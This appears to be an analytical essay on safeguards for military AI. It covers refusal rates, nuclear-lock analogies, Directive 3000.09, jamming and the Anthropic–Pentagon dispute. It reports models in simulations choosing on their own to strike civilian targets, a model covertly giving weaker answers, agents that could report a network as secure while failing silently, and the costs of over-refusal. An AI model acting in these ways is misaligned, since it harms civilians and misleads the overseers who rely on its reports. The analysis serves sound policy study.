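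Twenty false refusals may still be acceptable for nine correct ones. If each false refusal delays an analyst by ten minutes, the total is a little over three hours, which is a small loss if even one of the nine correctly refused requests was for a plan to shell a village. But if most of the nine were attempts to look up a colleague's address, and one of the 20 false refusals came during a rescue, the refusals did more harm than good. A military therefore can't judge the refusals by their overall rate alone. It would also need to know which tasks are falsely refused and how long people take to work around the refusals.

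Screening and supervision make improper requests rarer, so an even larger share of refusals are false. If only one request in 1,000 is improper, then for every 1,000 requests the same model refuses, on average, 20 proper ones and slightly less than one improper one. Armed forces can fairly argue that their users are better vetted than the public, and that a model with safeguards designed for the public will give them too many false refusals.

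### One lock fails, or every copy refuses

Suppose each of 100 nuclear weapons has a 1 per cent chance of a broken lock, and the faults are independent. On average, the force loses one weapon. The chance of losing more than three is about 2 per cent, and the chance of losing all 100 is practically zero. A planner can cover the risk with a few spare weapons.

Now suppose that 100 headquarters use copies of the same model, which refuses 1 per cent of the types of request they might send. The average loss is the same. But an enemy attack may lead all 100 to send the same type of request on the same morning, and if the model refuses that type, they all lose its help together. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many copies of a system fail in the same way at the same time, and adding more copies of the model would not prevent it.

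The contrast is less sharp in practice. Copies of a model can give different replies to the same question, so a few headquarters might get an answer and tell the others which wording worked. Nuclear safety devices did not always fail independently either. The mechanical block corroded in many W47 warheads because they shared a design. The main difference is that inspectors could find the corrosion by taking warheads apart, while a tester will find a model's refusal only by thinking of a question that triggers it.

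Adding a second model from another company helps less if both models tend to refuse the same requests. If each refuses 10 per cent of requests and their refusals are unrelated, both will refuse only 1 per cent. But Li and colleagues found that all three leading commercial models refused the scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet region. The researchers had replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A", so something else in the scenarios must have triggered the refusals. For an officer planning in the Middle East, three commercial suppliers would have been no better than one, although some of the models with downloadable weights would have answered.

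All of a model's customers can lose access to it at once for reasons unrelated to refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic disabled them for everyone, and security firms lost a tool overnight. A force that keeps a different model ready in case of shared refusals would also be partly protected against this kind of shutdown.

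### What refusals can prevent

Models are good at refusing direct requests to break the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for violations, such as advice on targeting civilians or using banned weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent. A PAL, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, offers no such protection, because it would unlock the weapon for an unlawful attack given the right code.

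Armed forces also expect their members to refuse plainly criminal orders. If software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, as the Pentagon's Maven system reportedly did in exercises, far fewer people could object. A model that refuses would replace a little of that lost human resistance. It would be a poor substitute, because a court can question a soldier who refuses and punish one who refused wrongly, but it may be better than nothing.

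Refusal training does much less to prevent a model's own bad choices. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, six copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy, attacks on military targets, and attacks on a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city. Gemini attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7 per cent. The average expected deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, based on casualty estimates from past conflicts.

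Attacks on civilian targets were a small share of all decisions. Llama averaged 3.5 per run, a little over 1 per cent of the maximum of 252 actions. An officer who checked a few dozen of its proposals might see nothing wrong. The models are now old, and listing a refugee camp among the possible targets may have made them more likely to choose it. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how a military version would behave.

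Both experiments included GPT-4o. It refused nearly every request to help attack civilians, yet in a third of the simulated crises it chose to attack them without being asked. The simulation is therefore a good argument for checking what a model proposes, but a weaker one for refusals, because those mostly respond to what the user asks.

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

A check can refer a case to a person instead of refusing it. Johns and colleagues suggest doing this with a separate program that examines a model's output against military law and flags doubtful cases. This would cover the model's own bad proposals as well as improper requests.

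Sending flagged requests to a person turns a block into a delay. In the example with 1,000 requests, the model would send 29 to a duty officer, who would release the 20 proper ones. At five minutes each, that would take less than two and a half hours, compared with 83 hours to review all 1,000. The duty officer would not see the one improper request that the model failed to flag, and might approve some of the nine it did flag out of habit, because most flagged requests would be false alarms. The arrangement resembles the two-person rule more than a PAL, because the user depends on a colleague within reach.

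A lighter option is to flag a request and answer it anyway. Claude Gov's monitor already works this way, and Anthropic cannot see the risk scores it records. Flagging doesn't delay or block requests in a crisis, but it also lets harmful requests through, and it helps only if someone in the government reads the scores and acts on them. It works better for misuse that builds up over weeks, such as an analyst repeatedly looking up a former spouse, than for a single lethal request.

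A model's refusal can at least include a reason, though older models often gave none. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o and found that 72 per cent were the same one-sentence apology, which left the user to guess what was wrong. Newer models give reasons more often. In the experiment with 322 unlawful prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an explanation in 80 per cent of cases, and some models cited the relevant law. An officer who learns that a model mistook a question about bomb disposal for one about bomb-making can correct it in seconds. But a dishonest user can also learn from the explanation what to change.

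Users should be able to tell when a safeguard has acted. A crew knows when a weapon is locked, but a model can give a deliberately weaker answer that looks like its best. Fable 5 originally did something similar to people developing advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After complaints, the company made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden restriction would be worse for an officer than a refusal, because the officer would not know to look for the answer elsewhere. Handing the question to a less capable model, as Fable 5 does in biology, is a reasonable compromise if the user can see that it has happened.

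The alternative closest to a PAL is to establish authority outside the conversation. Campbell (2026), summarising the Scale AI study in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, argues that authorisation should be a signal in the system itself and not just text in a prompt. A bomb-disposal officer could log in with a credential that permits questions about explosives, so the model would not have to guess whether a claim of permission was true. Permission could be granted before it was urgently needed, just as a weapon can be unlocked early. But the login would have the same weakness as a code, since anyone who stole it would get the same permissions.

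These choices matter more for AI agents. A person who gets a refusal can reword the request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may instead fail silently, for example by leaving a computer network exposed while reporting that it is secure. An agent that gets a refusal should therefore stop and alert someone, and exercises should check that it does.

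## Can limits set in advance replace approval at the moment of firing?

A commander who has no time to approve each shot can decide earlier, by limiting a weapon's targets, area, time and conditions before releasing it. This restricted autonomy still relies on human judgement, but the commander judges a type of attack rather than a particular target. Someone who lets a weapon attack any radar transmitter in a marked area for half an hour has to be confident about every radar likely to be switched on there. That confidence is reasonable on an enemy coast with only military radars, but not if the area includes a civilian airport.

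### A switch that a real launch closes

Nuclear weapons have long had limits set in advance. An environmental sensing device is a switch that lets arming continue only after sensing the physical conditions of a real delivery. These devices are typically accelerometers, which respond to the push of a launch, or barometers, which respond to the change in air pressure as a bomb falls, according to Jason Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper on how American weapons laboratories assure nuclear safety. Sandia Lab News describes a miniature version in which light bounces around a locked chamber until the device senses flight acceleration. A mirror then moves and directs the light to a cell that powers the firing system.

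These devices reduce readiness only slightly because a missile launched on a valid order accelerates, and the acceleration closes the switch. Nobody has to send a code or wait for one. The remaining risk is that the switch fails, and the Army objected on those grounds in the late 1950s when Sandia wanted the devices on ballistic missile warheads. The objection was valid, but a switch that fails once in 1,000 launches would disable only one warhead on average in a force of 1,000 missiles.

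More seriously, the devices cannot detect why a weapon is moving. When the B-52 broke up over Goldsboro in 1961, the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of one bomb's four safety mechanisms. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, note that accidents frequently mimic the way a weapon is delivered. A launch by a mutinous crew would also produce the same accelerometer readings as an ordered one.

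American designers therefore used sensing in addition to a human decision. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, modern safety requirements include two independent "stronglinks", rugged switches that keep electrical energy away from the firing system. One lets energy through only after a person enters a signal that the weapon does not store. The other responds to the weapon's trajectory. Plummer and Greenwood write that each signal is often a pattern of 24 events. If each event is one of two kinds, there are about 16.8 million possible patterns. Most stronglinks lock after a single wrong attempt.

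Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 accidents will both fail once in a million only if their failures are independent. Designers therefore prefer two different mechanisms, so that one flaw does not disable both.

### Which AI limits share this property

| Limit | What satisfies it | Does an ordered mission supply this by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | A clock on the weapon | Yes |
| Area | A position inside the boundary | Yes, while navigation works |
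| Target type | Sensor readings that match, such as a radar signal | Only if the target gives itself away |
| No civilians nearby | A correct reading of the scene | No |
| Contact with an operator | A working radio link | Not under jamming |

Limits on time and area most closely resemble the nuclear device, because a drone sent to the right place at the right time meets both without further human action. The limits can still keep it from attacking a real target just outside them, but the commander can foresee that risk and decide whether to accept it.

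The other limits depend on things outside the weapon. Engineers can calculate how a missile will accelerate years before launch, but they can't predict whether an enemy crew will switch on its radar. A rule against firing near civilians is even harder to apply, because the software has to recognise civilians. It may mistake soldiers for civilians and hold fire, which is much like a false refusal, or mistake civilians for soldiers and fire.

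Independence between limits matters here too. If a drone takes both its position and its time from satellite signals, an enemy who sends false signals could defeat the area limit and the time limit together. A separate onboard clock would keep the time limit working.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. The current public version (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general. The weapon that hunts any radar in an area is therefore autonomous under the directive, no matter how tight its limits are.

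The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and much of that judgement can come before release. A weapon must complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other factors that match the commander's intent. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. The department must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt.

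Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, is one of the three at the first stage. A substantial change to the software, the targets, the setting or the expected countermeasures requires a new review.

Weapons for the local defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them do not need this senior review if they intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave little time to respond or that involve more threats than the defenders can handle one by one. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones. In both cases the weapon may select only objects as targets, not people, and an operator must be able to stop it. Testing, legal review and the limits on time and area still apply.

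The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave little time for approval, and an incoming missile is easier to define in advance than a hostile person. The exemption may not cover Michael's own example, interceptors in orbit that protect a whole country, since that is hardly local defence.

The directive also addresses the always/never dilemma in its definition of failure, under which reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so a senior official can put readiness ahead of even the department's own restraints.

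### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for rules that respect the chain of command and keep pace with AI, and for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Tan described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December.

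CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the update's scope to count the software that assigns targets to drones and munitions as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. It argues that people still read the directive as being about the drones and munitions, although the software increasingly makes the important choice. If such a program sends 100 drones to 100 wrong buildings, each drone may still be within its own limits on area and time. The proposal seems right, because otherwise the limits apply to the drones but not to the program that directs them.

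Congress could write some of the directive's rules into law, which would put them beyond the authority of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

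It is hard to judge how well the directive works now. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

### Britain and China

Britain also accepts limits set in advance. A June 2022 Ministry of Defence policy ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but allowed that involvement to consist of setting the system's operating limits. Like the American phrase about appropriate judgement, "context-appropriate" leaves most of the decision about what is appropriate to whoever applies the policy.

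China's position rules out fewer weapons, though it looks stricter. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding a half-hour timer might be enough to make it acceptable. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object that definitions with such extreme thresholds leave out most weapons now in use or close to it.

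The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A shared standard on limits would have to either define the term first or set rules for particular functions without using it.

### Permission that rises and falls with the evidence

Fixed limits do not settle what a weapon should do when its sensors become unreliable halfway through a mission. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addresses this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions a weapon's software may take without new human input. A drone might begin with permission to attack and lose it when jamming disrupts its navigation, but keep permission to fly, observe and follow a target.

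Oktenli focuses mostly on how the drone regains permission to fire. If one clean position reading is enough, a drone could be free to fire immediately after 30 seconds of bad data. He argues that a weapon should lose permission at once but regain it slowly, after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent sensor has confirmed it or an operator has stepped in. Restored permission should also lapse if the evidence behind it changes, for example if the drone starts following a different vehicle.

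Engineers use a gap between two thresholds, called hysteresis, to stop machines from switching back and forth. A thermostat, for example, may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. In the invented example below, a drone scores the quality of its evidence from 0 to 100 every second. The first rule allows an attack whenever the score is at least 80. The second withdraws permission below 80 and restores it only at 90 or above. The third is the same as the second, except that the score must stay at 90 or above for three seconds in a row before permission is restored.

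| Second | Score | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and a wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 78 | No | No | No |
| 3 | 82 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 79 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 83 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | 77 | No | No | No |
| 7 | 86 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | 91 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 | 93 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | 92 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Permission changes six times in ten seconds with one threshold but only twice with two, because the score must then rise more than ten points to restore permission, and the swings around 80 are smaller than that. The gap between the thresholds stops the drone from firing for three seconds when the single-threshold rule would have allowed it, and the wait adds two more. Those seconds hardly matter to a drone circling over a road, but they could be decisive for a gun defending a ship. Oktenli therefore wants each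 weapon to have its own recovery rule, written down before use and tested under attack.

He argues that the proposal fits Directive 3000.09, and that Pentagon test rules already call for trials with electronic attack and misleading inputs. Testers would also plot the weapon's permission over time to check whether it falls when it should and whether it returns too soon. He reports no trials of his own, so the case for the idea depends on its logic and the long use of hysteresis elsewhere.

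### Jamming, and enemies who learn the limits

Jamming is the strongest reason to let weapons act without approval. CSIS calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Most of them crash or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link. Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, by CSIS's count, and one small attack drone can occupy three to six people. Nobody can approve an attack by a drone that has no link, but a commander can set its limits before launch, much as crews unlocked PALs early.

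Suppose jamming cuts the links of 60 out of 100 drones. If every attack needs approval, only the other 40 can attack. Suppose also that 40 of the 60 jammed drones can find a target on their own within preset limits. If one in 20 of those picks a wrong target, the force gains 38 proper attacks but also makes two wrongful ones. If one in four does, it gains 30 and makes ten wrongful ones. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for replacing approval with preset limits only if the drones' error rate is low in the conditions where they will fight.

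CSIS is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy. It states that nobody has done so on a drone, with Russia's V2U coming closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Its call for the United States to start experimenting immediately relies on the second claim.

An enemy can also exploit the limits. Oktenli considers the objection that if jamming takes away a weapon's permission to fire, the enemy will jam continuously and be safe. He replies that keeping full permission when the evidence is bad would not defeat the jamming and would only allow the weapon to shoot while uncertain. Designers should instead decide in advance what a weapon may still do when its evidence is poor. It might keep following a target, return to a set area, or still attack some types of target if several of its own sensors agree.

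This reply is good but incomplete, because slow recovery also helps a jammer. Under the third rule in the table, an enemy who spoils the evidence for one second in every three would keep the drone from firing, since it would never get three good seconds in a row. With a single threshold, the drone could fire two-thirds of the time. Oktenli is right that brief interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than constant jamming, but this makes it attractive for stopping a weapon from firing as well as for tricking it into firing. Requiring confirmation from an unjammed sensor before recovery would be better than requiring a longer wait.

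Enemies can learn the other limits too. They can wait until the half-hour is over, move outside the boundary or park a launcher beside a hospital. Environmental sensing devices guarded against accidents, which don't involve an opponent who learns. Commanders can vary the limits and keep them secret. Some evasions also help the attacker, since an air-defence crew that turns off its radar for half an hour to escape a drone cannot use it against aircraft. Soldiers following rules of engagement face the same tricks, although they may notice a pattern sooner than a machine would.

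An enemy might also want the weapon to fire. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter about the revised directive that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident to provoke a host country into restricting American use of its bases or airspace. A weapon tricked in this way could still stay within its area and time limits.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

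Limits set in advance can fail even if the enemy does nothing to exploit them, because events after release can make a permitted attack wrong. During the half-hour, a ceasefire may begin, a crew may try to surrender or friendly troops may capture the radar. The attack would still meet the limits on area, time and type of target. Someone approving the shot at the moment of firing might have refused it, if the news had reached them.

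The software may also misread conditions that its developers did not test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that a weapon trained in many climates but tested only in temperate Europe could do badly in the tropics, partly because developers keep adjusting it to suit the test site. These are mostly illustrations rather than measured failures of particular weapons, but the same sharp loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data is well documented in civilian AI.

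Nuclear engineers made a similar mistake. In the 1950s and 1960s, they calculated the chance of an accidental detonation using assumptions about how parts would behave in a fire. They assumed, for instance, that soldered joints would melt and break the circuit. Sandia's safety engineers tested parts and found that many of these assumptions were false. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to persuade managers and visiting officials.

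Weapon designers added "weaklinks", parts that a weapon needs to detonate but that fail early under stress. In a fuel fire, a capacitor melts before the stronglinks fail, so the weapon can no longer detonate, whatever caused the fire. This meant the designers did not have to foresee every accident.

An AI weapon has no complete equivalent of a nuclear weapon's weaklink. Software could stop the attack when a scene looks unlike its training data, but a model can misclassify a scene with high confidence. A timer or a small battery is closer to a weaklink because it ends the mission whether or not the software has detected a problem, but it can't prevent a mistake in the first minute. Stopping an AI weapon can also be dangerous, unlike disabling a nuclear weapon in a fire. If a ship's defensive gun shuts down in unfamiliar weather, the crew is exposed to the next missile.

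Preset limits can replace approval where a target is easy to define and its status is unlikely to change before the time limit expires. A missile diving at a ship meets both conditions, and a military radar on an enemy coast usually does. A man carrying a rifle in a village meets neither, because he may be a guard or a farmer and may drop the rifle before the strike.

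## Who should be able to withhold a capability, the government or the company that built it?

President Kennedy ordered the first locks on nuclear weapons, engineers at a government laboratory designed them, and American commanders held the codes. A subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran the laboratory, Sandia, for the government, but it had no say in when a crew could unlock a weapon. Some of the limits on military AI come instead from the company that built the product. Anthropic refused to remove two such limits from its contract terms for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a security risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the label was legal.

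### Two clauses and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and for most of that time the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's terms of use as a danger. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military terms were less restrictive than the public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side disputed these facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, which Anthropic won in the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026.

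In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if Claude did not suit it.

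On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department, but did not say the models were unsafe or insecure.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government bar a supplier from sensitive computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too risky to use and essential.

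Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning, Hegseth's under secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

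The government withheld far more of Claude from its own staff than Anthropic had proposed to withhold. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, told its teams to pause work that involved Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within days. Anthropic had no objection to most of this work. The ban hurt readiness more than the two clauses did, at least until the agencies found replacements. Hegseth could reply that a short disruption was worth it to avoid depending on a supplier he did not trust, and he gave the Pentagon six months to switch.

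### Why one designation fell and the other stood

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
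| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated after the orders of 27 February. The law allows a designation only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and Lin found nothing in the record about other measures the department had considered. She added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

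The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had already signalled more deference to the government in April, when it declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". In September it ruled for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, in an opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk.

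Their ruling depends on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk even if its intentions are good, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

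Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited the law to subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, and at the hearing in May she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Frazier similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

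The text partly supports both readings. Its list begins with sabotage and malice, which suggests it covers hostile acts, but a person can "extract data" without a bad motive, and "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary". The stronger objection to the majority's reading is that it covers too much. Every developer that trains a model to refuse some requests designs the product to deny a function, so a secretary could designate any of them after finding that the restrictions endangered national security and that no milder measure would suffice.

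The two rulings are compatible on the definitions, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they conflict on free speech. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept giving it work until it turned down a contract term. That sequence is good evidence that the contract started the dispute, but weaker evidence about why the government went beyond ending the contract. On that point, Lin had Hegseth's and Trump's angry posts and the fact that officials were soon discussing joint work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

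On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open that month, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

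### What a supplier can do to a model in use

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Lin found no evidence that the company could do either. The two limits were "purely contractual", and once Anthropic has handed over a model it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than update the existing model as it would ordinary software, and the replacement must pass the department's tests.

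The government eventually dropped its claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining specific reason was distrust of the company.

Whoever holds the code for a permissive action link (PAL) can keep a weapon locked when a crew wants to fire it. Anthropic is more like Sandia's engineers, who decided how a device would behave before it left the workshop and had no control over it afterward.

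The appeals majority replied that Anthropic's control over training matters, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They are right that a military which wants current models must keep returning to its suppliers. But the old version keeps working in the meantime, so a supplier that turned against the department could make it fall behind over months but could not stop a raid halfway through.

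Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took up Hegseth's "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail. A refusal that testers missed could cause such a failure, but it would come from Claude's training, not the contract. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", which includes respect for privacy and political freedom, and separately keeps it from helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have changed that training, and a replacement supplier's models will have trained refusals too. The remedy for unexpected refusals is testing and a spare model, and neither the clause nor the designation provides them.

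The courts also disagreed about the Anthropic executive's question after the Venezuelan raid. The D.C. Circuit treated it as a dispute about whether the contract barred the use, "leaving the Department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Lin noted that the record did not show what worried the executive, and that Amodei had told the department before the designations that the company had no objection. Her account is more persuasive on this point, because a question about a contract may leave officers unsure whether they are allowed to use a model but gives them no reason to think the model will stop.

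A contract can still hold up an operation even when the software does nothing to stop it. Suppose a commander wants to add a new targeting program the night before an attack, and the legal adviser cannot tell whether it counts as lethal autonomous warfare. The cautious choice is to leave it out. Anthropic's wording would then have kept the commander from using the program, even though the company did nothing and may never learn of the case. This gives Anthropic some power over operations, though less than the "veto" Hegseth described, and clearer drafting would reduce it further.

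### The objection to a private veto

The best argument against supplier limits concerns who is accountable for them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

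People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to another company's. A supplier with a large business in one country could forbid the use of its model against that country. Another could forbid support for an ally its founder disliked. Voters cannot remove a chief executive who sets bad limits on the armed forces, the way they can remove a president.

Amodei claimed a narrower right, to decline certain kinds of work and to say so in advance. In his public refusal he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The department had accepted those terms through its contractors before it came to rely on Claude. A buyer who knows about a limit beforehand can plan for it, as a crew can plan for a lock whose code arrives with the order.

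Such a limit is less of a veto the more suppliers the department can turn to. Suppose each supplier has a one-in-five chance of declining a particular use. With one supplier, the department has a one-in-five chance of going without, but with four that decide independently, the chance falls to one in 625. Michael's alarm was reasonable when the dispute began, because Claude was then among very few models on classified networks. By February, however, Hegseth was telling Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

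Suppliers may not decide independently. Four companies might all decline to provide a capability because their own tests had shown the same fault. The department would then be without it, but would also have received a useful warning.

### The company's knowledge of its own product

A supplier has a good claim to be heard on whether its product works. Anthropic's usage policy described forbidden uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", and Amodei gave the same reason for excluding autonomous weapons. Makers of aircraft and ammunition also tell the armed forces what their products cannot safely do, and nobody regards a limit such as a maximum take-off weight as a veto.

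But an air force that exceeds an aircraft's maximum weight does so at its own risk, and in a desperate war it may be right to. The commander decides whether to follow the manufacturer's limit. Anthropic claimed more authority than such a manufacturer does, because it wanted its judgement to bind the customer.

A limit based on reliability should also end when the reliability improves. Under the contract, the ban on autonomous weapons could lapse once a model had misidentified fewer than an agreed number of targets in trials that both sides accepted. The two sides could then settle the matter by testing the model instead of arguing about who has authority. The ban on mass surveillance is harder to treat this way. Amodei gave a technical reason for it, that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But he also worried about democratic values, and a more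 accurate model would make that worry worse because it would be more effective at surveillance.

The majority's ruling may make suppliers less useful as a source of warnings. Safety engineering needs people, both in government and at its suppliers, who can object without being ruined. Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters. An executive who has watched this will hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model is not ready for something the secretary wants. Stevens's dissent over the Pershing II exercises was a warning of this kind.

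### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that society should decide democratically how much harm it will accept from such systems. They would leave the decision to neither the government nor the company. Early risk analysis for nuclear systems helped set such thresholds, but they argue that AI companies have taken over setting them without any public decision.

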